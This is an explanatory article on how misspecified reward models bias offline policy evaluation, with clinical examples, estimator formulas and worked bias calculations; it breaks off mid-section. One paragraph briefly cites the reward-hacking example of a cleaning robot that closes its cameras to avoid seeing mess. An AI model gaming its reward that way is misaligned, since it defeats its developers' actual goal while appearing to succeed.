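# Reward-model misspecification in offline policy evaluation

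## What a reward model does in offline policy evaluation

Offline policy evaluation, also called off-policy evaluation, uses only records of decisions made by one policy to estimate how well a different policy would do. It is needed when trying out the new policy would be expensive, risky or unethical. Jiang and Li (2015) give robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy as examples in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Many of the standard methods rely on a reward model, a function fitted to the records to predict how well an action will turn out. If that function cannot represent how outcomes depend on the circumstances and the action, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many records there are.

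*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of a hospital that gives patients potassium intravenously and wants to know how well a new dosing rule would work. Abnormal potassium levels can lead to cardiac arrest, so the hospital wants to evaluate the rule before using it on any patient, and it has only the records of patients treated under the old rule. These records show what happened after the dose each patient received, but not what would have happened after a different dose. The hospital needs that missing information when the two rules give different doses.

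### One decision, then several

Mandyam and colleagues studied this case using MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records for more than 65,000 admitted patients. The state, s, describes the patient at the moment of decision with 20 numbers covering vital signs, medications and fixed characteristics. The action, a, is one of five dose levels. The reward, r, is 1 if the patient's potassium is within the reference range two hours later and 0 otherwise.

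A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The logging policy, π_b, which many papers call the behavior policy, generated the actions in the data. The hospital wants to know the performance of the target policy, π_e. In the MIMIC-IV study, the logging policy was clinicians' usual dosing of patients without kidney disease, and the target policy was their dosing of patients with kidney disease, who receive smaller doses.

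A problem of this shape, with one decision per case and a reward visible only for the action taken, is a contextual bandit. It assumes that the treatment of one patient has no effect on which patient comes next. Writing r(s,a) for the true mean reward of action a in state s, the value of the target policy is

V(π_e) = E_s [ Σ_a π_e(a|s) r(s,a) ],

where E_s is the average over the patients who arrive. In the potassium case this number has a plain reading: it is the share of patients whose level would be in range two hours after the dose if the new rule chose every dose.

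Potassium treatment usually involves more than one decision, though. In *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care*, Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues (2022) modeled it as a series of decisions at six-hour intervals, so each dose affects the patient's state at the next decision. The state had 52 factors, each action combined a dose with a route (by mouth, by vein or both), and the reward penalized levels outside the reference range and the cost of each route.

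The usual description of such a series is a Markov decision process. It adds to the states, actions and rewards a transition rule, P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, with no need for the earlier history. It also adds a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. Over H decisions the value becomes

V(π_e) = E [ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) ],

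where the average is over the courses of events that would occur if π_e made every choice. The contextual bandit is the case H = 1, as Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out.

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the daily decision whether to give loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, across 36,570 hospitalizations. They sorted patients into 60 states and gave a reward only at the end of the stay (or after eight days), which was 100 for a patient who left alive and −100 for one who died. For hospitalizations in which their new policy differed meaningfully from clinicians' usual practice, they estimated a mortality of 2.2% under the new policy, against 3.8% under the clinicians' practice, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction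 of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. No clinician had followed the new policy, so the 2.2% is an estimate from old records, and its reliability depends on whether the estimator's assumptions hold.

### Three estimators

Take n records of single decisions, each with a state s_i, an action a_i and a reward r_i.

The direct method begins with the reward model. The analyst fits a function r̂(s,a) to the records and then averages its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

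V̂_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π_e(a|s_i) r̂(s_i,a).

For each patient, the model predicts the chance of success at each of the five doses. The direct method weights these predictions according to the new rule and averages the results over patients. The recorded rewards affect the estimate only through the fitting of r̂. The estimate is right when the errors of r̂ average out to zero over the target policy's actions, which in practice means that r̂ has to be accurate for those actions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts typically fit r̂ without reference to π_e, so the fit may be good in regions irrelevant to the new policy and poor where it matters.

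Importance sampling, also known as inverse propensity scoring, does without a reward model. It multiplies each reward in the records by an importance weight, w_i = π_e(a_i|s_i)/π_b(a_i|s_i), and averages:

V̂_IS = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i.

If the old rule gave a high dose to 20% of patients in some state and the new rule would give it to 60% of them, each high-dose record from that state counts three times. This method requires the correct probability of each recorded action under π_b, called its propensity. It also requires overlap, meaning that the logging policy sometimes took each action that the target policy would take. A website that picks its advertisements by a known random rule can store the exact probabilities. Hospital records do not contain them, so Mandyam and colleagues had to estimate both dosing policies from what clinicians did.

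The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds an importance-weighted average of the reward model's errors on the actions in the records:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_a π_e(a|s_i) r̂(s_i,a) + w_i ( r_i − r̂(s_i,a_i) ) ].

Suppose the reward model predicts that one patient has a 0.5 chance of success under the new rule as a whole and a 0.6 chance with the high dose the patient received, and that the patient's weight is 3. If the treatment worked, the patient contributes 0.5 + 3 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.7 to the average; if it failed, the contribution is 0.5 + 3 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.3. Neither figure is a valid probability, but if the high dose works 60% of the time, the corrections average to zero over many such patients and the average contribution is 0.5. If the true rate is different, the corrections don't average to zero, and the remainder moves the estimate toward the true value.

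When overlap holds, this estimator needs either an accurate reward model or accurate action probabilities, which is why it is called doubly robust. The guarantee fails when both are wrong, which can happen if both omit the same variable. Analysts also need to fit r̂ on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another, because the usual proofs assume that r̂ is independent of the data used for the estimate. The method remains standard, and *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) adopts it for these reasons.

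All three extend to sequences. The direct method replaces r̂ with Q̂(s,a), an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and obeying π_e afterward. Importance sampling multiplies the weights of successive decisions together, so that the reward at step t carries the product w_0 × w_1 × … × w_t. For the doubly robust estimator, Jiang and Li work backward through each patient's record. Setting D_H = 0 after the last decision, they compute

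D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t ( r_t + γ D_(t+1) − Q̂(s_t,a_t) ), with V̂(s) = Σ_a π_e(a|s) Q̂(s,a),

and average D_0 over the records. At each step this is the one-decision formula again, with the rest of the patient's course standing in for part of the reward.

### Measuring the error

Imagine that the hospital could collect n records afresh many times and compute an estimate each time. The bias of an estimator is the average of those estimates minus the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the reward. Root mean squared error combines the two:

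RMSE = √( E[(V̂ − V)²] ) = √( bias² + variance ).

The amount of data can determine which estimator has the smaller RMSE. Suppose the true value is 0.70. A direct-method estimate with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an RMSE of about 0.063. An importance-sampling estimate with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08 has a larger RMSE, 0.08, even though it is unbiased. With sixteen times as many records, both standard deviations fall to a quarter of their size. The importance-sampling RMSE then drops to 0.02, but the direct method's falls only to about 0.060 because nearly all of its error was bias.

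Dudík and colleagues observed the same division in an experiment on nine public classification datasets. They treated each possible label as an action and hid the outcome of every action except one that they picked at random. They could compute a policy's true value from the full labels, and they knew the exact action probabilities because they had made the random choice themselves. Their reward model was linear. Over 500 repetitions on each dataset, the direct method had a much larger bias than importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, which were unbiased. The doubly robust estimator also had a lower RMSE than importance sampling. The exact probabilities matter to this result, and they would not have been available from hospital records.

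Importance sampling is unbiased, but its variance grows steeply with the length of the sequence. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, which the logging policy chooses with equal probability. If the target policy always takes the same action, a record has weight 2^H when all H of its choices match and weight zero otherwise. At ten decisions, only about one record in 1,024 has nonzero weight. A reward model avoids this problem, which is a large part of its appeal. However, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods across eight simulated environments and found that no method or family of methods was consistently the most accurate.

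### Where the error comes from

Three different troubles can make an estimate wrong, and they respond differently to more data.

One source of error is having too few records. Chance variation in who was treated and how they fared adds random error to both the fitted reward model and the final average. This error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so quadrupling the data halves it.

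Lack of overlap is another matter. If the hospital has never prescribed a drug, Mandyam and colleagues observe, no method can reliably evaluate a policy that recommends it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out what importance sampling does in that situation. Its bias equals

−E_s [ Σ π_e(a|s) r(s,a) ], summing over the actions with π_b(a|s) = 0,

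so in effect it scores every untried action as zero. If the new rule gave an untried dose to 20% of patients and the dose worked for 80% of them, the estimate would come out 0.16 too low. Further records from the same logging policy would leave that gap as it is. The direct method does return a figure for the untried dose, but only by extrapolating from other doses, and *DOLCE* (2025) calls the resulting bias irreducible because the data hold no information about rewards there. An action that the logging policy took rarely is a milder case: its records exist, they are few and carry large weights, and more data helps.

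Misspecification means that the true function r(s,a) lies outside the class of functions that the reward model can represent, often because the model omits or distorts part of the state. A model with no input for kidney function must give the same prediction for two patients who differ only in that respect. More records make this prediction more precise, but the model still can't distinguish the patients. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, define the misspecification error as the smallest error that any function in the class attains, and distinguish it from statistical error, which vanishes as the sample grows. They add that the class rarely contains the true function in practice, and that the size of the misspecification is largely unknown. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) also warns of high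 bias in the direct method when the reward model is poorly specified.

"Reward misspecification" has a second, probably more common meaning in writing on AI safety. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies it to a training reward that fails to rank outcomes as the developers would. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its cameras. In this second sense the AI system has the wrong goal, whereas in offline policy evaluation the goal is fixed (potassium in range after two hours) and the reward model mispredicts whether it will be met. Even a perfect reward model would not show whether that goal is good for patients.

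In applied work, reward-model misspecification and missing overlap tend to occur together. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions for a bowel disease, estimated its policy's value with a reward model that combined many decision trees. Its discussion of limitations mentions both misspecification and treatments that the records rarely or never contain. The researchers restricted their policy to treatment intensities that clinicians had actually used, which is a reasonable guard against missing overlap but does not help if the reward model has the wrong form for the remaining treatments. A narrow confidence interval would not reveal that error either, because the usual interval reflects only how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Jiang and Li consider the bias from an inadequate function class generally hard to quantify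 from the data, so they distrust evaluations that rely on regression alone.

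## Find what the reward model cannot represent

The confidence interval does not reveal misspecification, so an evaluator has to look for it directly. This is easiest before fitting anything, by listing what could affect the reward and checking whether the model will have each item as an input and can fit its effect. The table does this for the potassium example, assuming that both the clinicians and the new dosing rule use the patient's exact potassium level and kidney function.

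| Gap | Example | Does it affect reward? | Did the logging policy respond to it? | Does the target policy respond to it? | Would a more flexible model fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable never recorded | How ill the patient looked | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Variable recorded but dropped | Kidney function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the analyst adds it back |
| Coarser, noisier or outdated version | Yesterday's potassium level instead of today's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
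| Binned values | Potassium stored as low, normal or high | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representation built for another purpose | Doctors' notes compressed to predict billing codes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the analyst goes back to the notes |
| Wrong functional form | A straight line for potassium level, when success peaks at middle levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough records |
| Missing interaction between state and action | The same effect of a high dose whatever the kidney function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough records |
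| Missing time index | Hours since admission | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the analyst adds it |
| Wrong horizon | Only the first dose counted, although treatment continues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it needs the later doses and outcomes |

### What the answers imply

The model can omit a variable that has no effect on reward. When there are several decisions, "reward" must include later rewards, because a variable that changes tomorrow's potassium level also changes tomorrow's outcome.

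The reward model can leave out some variables that affect reward. Suppose that breakfast changes a patient's potassium level, but neither the clinicians nor the new rule uses breakfast to choose the dose. Among patients who otherwise look alike, those who get a given dose then have the same mix of breakfasts under both policies. The average outcome in the records for that dose is therefore the right one to use for a single decision.

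A missing variable can bias the reward model when the policy that produced the data responded to it. If clinicians gave lower doses to patients who looked very ill, the low-dose records come mostly from those patients, and the fitted model will understate how well a low dose works for everyone else. Statisticians call such a variable an unmeasured confounder. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments based partly on the chart and partly on intuition or private information.

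A different error arises if only the target policy responds to the omitted variable. Imagine a website that showed advertisements at random and now wants to choose them by the user's location, which its reward model omits. The model predicts an advertisement's average click rate over all locations, but the new policy would show it only where it does well, so the model's estimate is too low. The website can correct the estimate with the action probabilities it stored. A hospital has to estimate those probabilities, so it must then check whether its estimates omit the same variable as the reward model.

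*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives an exact condition for when missing detail matters. Suppose an evaluator receives a reduced version of each case, along with the action and the outcome. These data determine the target policy's value, whatever the rewards are, if and only if all cases with the same reduced record have the same importance weight, π_e/π_b, for each action. A target policy can therefore use only fields in the reduced record and still have a value that the data cannot determine, because the logging policy may have used details that the record omits.

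### Why these gaps are common

Hospitals keep records mainly for treatment and billing, not for evaluation. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which used several hospital databases, lists factors that its description of the patient may have missed: control of the source of infection, decisions about antimicrobial drugs, clinicians' judgment and earlier treatment. Other variables are too expensive to collect. In *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability*, Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva (2023) mention a patient's genetic profile and exposure to pollution, which could affect treatment but may not be feasible to measure.

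A hidden variable doesn't have to be very strong to undo a result. The OVISS study estimated from the records of more than 14,000 patients that a learned rule for starting the drug vasopressin in septic shock would reduce deaths, with an odds ratio of 0.81. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, uses an E-value of 1.46 to explain how sensitive this result is to hidden variables. A hidden variable associated with both vasopressin use and death, by a risk ratio of 1.46 each, could be enough to explain the association.

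The action column can be wrong too. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes that a treatment record may differ from what the patient received because of late charting, documentation mistakes or administrative coding, and that data holders sometimes release only coarsened actions to protect privacy. Timing causes similar problems. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends recording separately when an event happened and when its data became available. If a nurse draws blood at eight and the laboratory reports at ten, a clinician who chose a dose at nine did not have the result. A model that uses the result for that decision misrepresents what the logging policy responded to.

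Analysts also add gaps when they prepare the data. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) list 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps, a convention popularized by a well-known 2018 paper. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. In one of their two setups, the direct-method estimate on four-hour data was the same for the policies trained at all four step lengths, 95.30 out of 100. On one-hour data, the estimates ranged from 93.38 to 96.87. Sun and Tang selected the policies separately for each dataset, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that coarse steps can hide differences between policies.

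However, shorter steps make the importance weights more variable, because they put more decisions into each patient's record. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative, reached only about 80 on one-hour data, compared with more than 350 on eight-hour data. The same study used a network to compress each patient's history into 128 numbers, and Sun and Tang trained it to reproduce the current measurements and predict the next ones. They did not train it to predict survival, which was the reward, so it could have discarded details that matter for survival but not for the next measurements.

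Large recommendation systems compress their inputs for speed. Yahoo! reduced 1,193 user features to six numbers to choose what to show in its Today Module, and Lee and colleagues note that the public dataset, which supports offline policy evaluation, contains only those six numbers. Their result suggests that the data owner can partly make up for the missing features, without releasing them, by adding a label that groups cases with similar importance weights. In 24 tasks built from KuaiRec, a video-recommendation dataset, a label with at most 64 categories narrowed the range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93%.

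With little data, analysts often choose a simple model on purpose. The diuretic study, for example, uses 60 states, which leaves more records in each state but means everyone within a state is modeled as the same. Companies that run their own logging policy usually find it easier to model that policy than rewards, but Dudík and colleagues say that perfect action probabilities are rare in web search and advertising because of engineering constraints.

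Including many inputs does not prevent misspecification. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a Korean registry and a state with 421 features. One part of the reward, the change in symptoms over the first 24 hours, was missing for about 80% of the main cohort of 44,894 patients, and the standard analysis counted each missing value as zero. The other part came from the patient's later disability. Among 35,744 patients with a one-year follow-up, the learned policy appeared to outperform physicians by 0.0133, on a scale where 1 is the full range from no symptoms to death. Rhee then used a model to predict each patient's disability from baseline information but not treatment, and subtracted that prediction from the patient's outcome. This changed the advantage to −0.0004.

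Rhee's explanation is that the reward had mostly reflected how ill the patients were to begin with. The subtraction changes the true value of both policies by the same amount, so an accurate evaluation would have found about the same difference between them before and after. The difference disappeared, which also suggests that the fitted model had failed to separate stroke severity from the effect of treatment.

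### Rewards missing not at random

Missing rewards are most harmful when a reward's value affects whether it is recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives examples from medicine and marketing. Patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip a quality-of-life questionnaire. An advertiser can easily record that a user bought nothing, but may miss a large purchase if the user clicks an ad on a phone and buys on a computer. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", which means that even among cases with the same state and action, the recorded rewards differ systematically from the missing ones.

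Filling in missing rewards with a model fitted to the recorded ones fails because the model learns the average reward among recorded cases. If 70% of the patients who returned the questionnaire were doing well, the model will predict 0.7 for similar patients who did not return it, even if only 20% of those non-responders were doing well.

Wei and colleagues use the next state to recover the missing information. A patient who skips the questionnaire may still have blood tests and vital signs the next day, and these are related to how the patient was doing. The method looks for a function b(s,a,s') of the state, the action and the next state that satisfies

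E[ b(s,a,s') | r, s, a ] = r.

In other words, among patients with a given true reward, b must average to that reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for patients who are doing well and 0 for the others, and the next day's tests are normal for 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. Setting b to 1.4 after a normal test and −0.6 after an abnormal one satisfies the condition, since 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. If 100 patients have missing questionnaires and 20 of them were doing well, on average 40 will have normal tests and 60 abnormal ones. The mean of b is then (40 × 1.4 − 60 × 0.6)/100 = 0.2, which equals their true mean reward.

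The analyst can find b using only the patients whose rewards are on record, then use it to fill in the missing rewards and estimate the value as usual. This requires that, among patients with the same state, action and reward, the next state is independent of whether the reward was recorded. The assumption would fail if a complication made a patient miss the questionnaire and also changed the next day's tests. The next state must also carry enough information to distinguish the possible rewards. If the tests were normal for 50% of one group and 45% of the other, b would have to be 11 and −9, and small sampling errors would have large effects.

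To test the method, Wei and colleagues took the records of 13,943 sepsis patients, each with ten four-hour steps, and deleted some of the rewards, with low rewards more likely to be deleted. They measured errors against an estimate based on all the rewards. With 20% of rewards missing, the new method had an error of 0.05, compared with 1.59 for ignoring the missing rewards and 3.27 for filling them in from the recorded ones. With 80% missing, the errors were 2.66, 9.44 and 17.70. The estimate from complete data was only 2.32 in that case, so the new method's estimate was still more than twice as high.

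The test was also favorable because the reward was the improvement in an organ-failure score from one step to the next, and the state includes that score. The current and next states together therefore determine the reward exactly, which would not be true if the reward came from a quality-of-life questionnaire. An earlier method, from *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), handles people who drop out of a study altogether by giving more weight to the records of similar people who stayed. Wei and colleagues adapted it to missing rewards for comparison, and its error was 1.20 with 20% of rewards missing and 9.59 with 80% missing.

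### Actions absent from the records

Sometimes the missing rewards belong to an action that nobody could have taken when the data were collected, such as recommending a film that had not come out yet. Unlike importance sampling, which scores such an action as zero, a reward model can at least make a prediction from the film's features, and London and Joachims (2020), in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, work out how errors in that prediction affect the estimate. The direct method is exposed to the model's errors on all the target policy's actions. With exact action probabilities, the bias of the doubly robust estimator is only

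E_s [ Σ π_e(a|s) ( r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) ) ], summing over the new actions only.

The records can correct the model's errors on old films but not on new ones. If the new policy recommends new films 10% of the time and the model overstates their reward by 0.2, the doubly robust estimate is 0.02 too high.

Knowing a new action's features helps only if the model combines them correctly. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi et al., 2026) uses the example of video thumbnails that differ in the characters shown and in the position and size of the title. A new thumbnail may combine features that have each appeared before. An additive model, which gives each feature a separate effect, can then predict the reward, but the prediction is biased if the features interact, for example if large titles work well with one character but cover the faces when there are two.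 The paper's method, which is for learning policies that choose new actions, allows for interactions among some of the features, but it needs records that contain the relevant combinations of those features.

An evaluator can also borrow data from somewhere that has already tried the action. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, propose grouping similar hospitals, countries or user segments. For a drug that is new to one hospital, their estimator starts from that hospital's reward model and corrects it with importance-weighted errors from the whole group. This works if the model's error at that hospital matches the weighted average of its errors across the group. That is a weaker requirement than an accurate reward model, but the hospital cannot check it for a drug it has never used.

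### What a larger network can fix

A larger network can fit curves and interactions that nobody specified if the records cover the relevant states and actions, but it cannot give different predictions for two cases with identical inputs. Even a very flexible model, when fitted by least squares, is driven toward the average reward among logged cases that share an input and an action. That average depends on how the logging policy chose its actions.

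Chaudhari and colleagues show this with a small example in which two different states produce the same observation. Going up earns 10 in the first state and −10 in the second. A logging policy that went up at the previous step always arrives in the first state, so a reward model fitted to its data predicts 10 for going up from this observation. If the logging policy went down at the previous step, the fitted model predicts −10. Even with unlimited data, each model is right for the policy that generated its data and wrong for the other one.

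In this case, the recorded previous action shows which state the system is in, so adding it to the input would solve the problem, while adding layers to the network would not. Sun and Tang used a recurrent network for a similar reason, so that the patient's state could reflect earlier measurements and treatments. Other recorded variables can sometimes stand in for a missing one. For example, urine output gives some indication of kidney function, and a flexible model can make better use of it than a linear one. How much this helps depends on how closely the recorded variables track the missing one, which the evaluator cannot learn from records that omit it.

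## Work out where the direct method settles with unlimited data

An evaluator who has found a gap in the reward model can often calculate the bias it causes. The calculation assumes unlimited data from the same logging policy, which removes chance variation and leaves only the effect of misspecification. The direct method's estimate then converges to a fixed number, and the bias is the difference between that number and the true value.

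### The limit of a least-squares fit

Analysts commonly fit the reward model by least squares. From the class of functions the model can represent, they choose the f that minimizes

(1/n) Σ_i ( r_i − f(s_i,a_i) )².

As n grows, this average approaches its expected value under the logging distribution, meaning over states as they arrive and actions as π_b chooses them. Writing R for the reward of one random record, the expected value splits into two parts:

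E_b[ (R − f(s,a))² ] = E_b[ (R − r(s,a))² ] + E_b[ (r(s,a) − f(s,a))² ].

The cross term is zero because R differs from its mean, r(s,a), only by noise that averages out within each state and action. The first part is that noise, which the choice of f does not affect. The fit therefore converges to the function in the class closest to the true one, with closeness measured over the logged states and actions. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) credits the general result to Huber and White.

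If the class contains the true function, the limit is the true function, whatever the logging policy did. Otherwise the limit depends on where the logged cases lie. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that in linear regression the coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true mean is nonlinear. Two hospitals whose patients respond identically to potassium could fit the same linear model and get different coefficients because their clinicians favor different doses.

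For a missing variable, the limit has a simple form. Split the state into s = (x,z), where the model sees x but not z. If the model is flexible enough to fit any function of x and a, it converges to

r̂(x,a) = E_b[ r(x,z,a) | x, a ] = Σ_z p_b(z|x,a) r(x,z,a).

Here p_b(z|x,a) is the share of logged cases with that x and action a that have hidden value z. By Bayes' rule it equals p(z|x) π_b(a|x,z) / π_b(a|x), so it depends on how the logging policy chose actions. The average result of giving action a to everyone with a given x would use p(z|x) instead. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) traces confounding bias to this difference.

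Dudík and colleagues show that the direct method's bias is the model's error, r̂ − r, averaged over the target policy's actions. Substituting the limit above gives, for one decision,

Bias = E_x [ Σ_a π_e(a|x) Σ_z ( p_b(z|x,a) − p_e(z|x,a) ) r(x,z,a) ].

In this formula, π_e(a|x) is the overall rate at which the target policy takes action a among cases with a given x, and p_e(z|x,a) is the distribution of the hidden values z among the cases with that x that would receive a. The bias therefore depends on how the cases that received each action under the old policy differ from those that would receive it under the target policy.

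### A hospital that treats its sickest patients

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. With treatment, 90% of mild and 50% of severe cases recover. Without it, the figures are 80% and 20%, so treatment helps both groups. The clinicians treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. The records of 1,000 patients would then look like this, apart from chance variation:

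| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 340 (68%) |

A reward model that omits severity can learn only the bottom row. It predicts 0.58 for treating a patient and 0.68 for not treating one, so the direct method assigns those values to the policies of treating everyone and treating no one. The true values are (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 and (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50. The direct method therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and more records would make the hospital more confident in that ranking without correcting it.

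Real data can behave the same way. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture procedure in 83%. But surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons had operated on 77% of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, but on only 24% of those with small stones. Weighting each treatment's success rates by the share of all 700 patients with each stone size gives about 83% for operating on everyone and 78% for using the puncture procedure on everyone. This reverses the raw comparison and is correct if stone size is the only variable that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

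The blind model does get one policy right, the hospital's existing practice of treating half of all patients. It estimates a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.63, and 630 of the 1,000 patients recovered. This agreement is not evidence that the model can evaluate a different policy, because a least-squares model with an intercept always reproduces the average reward in the data used to fit it.

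### When the omission does no harm

Now suppose that the hospital had assigned treatment by coin flip. Half of the treated patients would then be mild cases and half severe, and the same would be true of the untreated patients. The blind model would learn 0.70 for treatment and 0.50 for no treatment. The table compares its estimates under both ways of logging, for four target policies:

| Target policy | True value | Estimate, severe cases treated more often | Estimate, treatment assigned at random |
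|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Treat only severe cases | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Treat only mild cases | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

With random assignment, the estimates for treating everyone and for treating no one are exactly right. The model still mispredicts every individual. It gives each treated patient a 0.70 chance when the true chance is 0.9 or 0.5, but these errors cancel in the average.

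For one decision and a model flexible in x, omitting z does not bias the estimated value if, given x, neither policy's choice of action depends on z. Then p_b(z|x,a) and p_e(z|x,a) both equal p(z|x), so every term of the bias is zero. This result also requires overlap, and it does not extend to several decisions, where z can also affect what happens next.

That condition is sufficient, but the exact one is a little wider. The two mixes of hidden cases are the same whenever the importance weight, given x and a, does not depend on z. Lee, Zou and Kosorok derived this condition for reduced records. It explains why the blind model correctly values the hospital's existing practice, even though that practice responds strongly to severity. With the original records, the estimate for treating only severe cases is also off by only 0.02, because the clinicians were already treating mostly severe cases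 and the treated group in the records therefore resembles the group that the new policy would treat.

An evaluator can usually check whether the target policy depends on z by reading its list of inputs, since any input that the reward model lacks counts as part of z. Even an input that seems harmless can matter. For example, a rule based on the patient's ward responds to severity if severe cases go to particular wards. The logging policy is easy to check when software made the choices. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the assumption of no hidden influence on both action and reward holds by construction when a system randomizes its actions given the observed context. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that, for clinicians, the same assumption means that the data capture all the information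 they used to choose treatments. The direct method also requires this information to be among the reward model's inputs.

### When only one policy responds

In the two lower rows of the table, treatment was random but the target policy uses severity. The blind model's estimate for treating only severe cases is 0.60, but the true value is 0.65. Its estimate for the opposite policy, treating only mild cases, is also 0.60, but the true value is 0.55. The model gives the same estimate for every policy that treats half of the patients, because it cannot represent any benefit from choosing which half to treat.

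A short derivation gives the size of this error. When the logging policy ignores z, the model's limit is r̂(x,a) = E[ r(x,z,a) | x ]. For a given x and action a, the direct method therefore counts

E[ π_e(a|x,z) | x ] × E[ r(x,z,a) | x ],

while the true contribution to the value is

E[ π_e(a|x,z) r(x,z,a) | x ].

The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance. Summing over actions and averaging over x,

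Bias = −E_x [ Σ_a Cov( π_e(a|x,z), r(x,z,a) | x ) ].

For the policy that treats only severe cases, the covariance for treatment is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.10, and for no treatment it is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.15. Their sum is 0.05, so the bias is −0.05, as in the table.

With two actions, the sum reduces to the covariance between the probability of treatment and the effect of treatment. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 in mild cases and 0.3 in severe ones. The direct method therefore undervalues a policy that directs treatment to the patients who benefit most and overvalues one that directs it to those who benefit least. If treatment raised the chance of recovery by 0.2 in both groups, the covariance would be zero, and omitting severity would not bias the estimate for any target policy, however strongly severity affected recovery.

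The evaluator can use this to bound the error, because a covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which here are 0.5 for the treatment probability and 0.1 for the effect. Even without data on severity, a clinician's estimate of how much the effect is likely to vary among similar patients would give a rough bound on the bias.

The opposite case, in which only the logging policy responds to z, gives

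Bias = E_x [ Σ_a π_e(a|x) Cov( π_b(a|x,z), r(x,z,a) | x ) / π_b(a|x) ].

For treating everyone in the original example, the covariance is 0.29 − 0.35 = −0.06, and dividing by the overall treatment rate of 0.5 gives the bias of −0.12. The bias now depends on how z relates to the reward itself, so a constant treatment effect doesn't prevent it. If treatment added 0.2 in both groups, mild cases would recover 100% of the time with treatment and severe cases 40%. The true value of treating everyone would still be 0.70, but the blind model's estimate would be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. With randomized records, only hidden variables that change the effect of an action can bias the estimate, but with clinicians' records, any hidden variable that predicts recovery and influenced treatment can.

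### The wrong functional form

A model can also have every relevant input and still be unable to fit the shape of the reward function. Suppose that all patients are alike and that the reward depends only on which of three equally spaced doses they receive. The model is a straight line in the dose, but the true success rate peaks in the middle:

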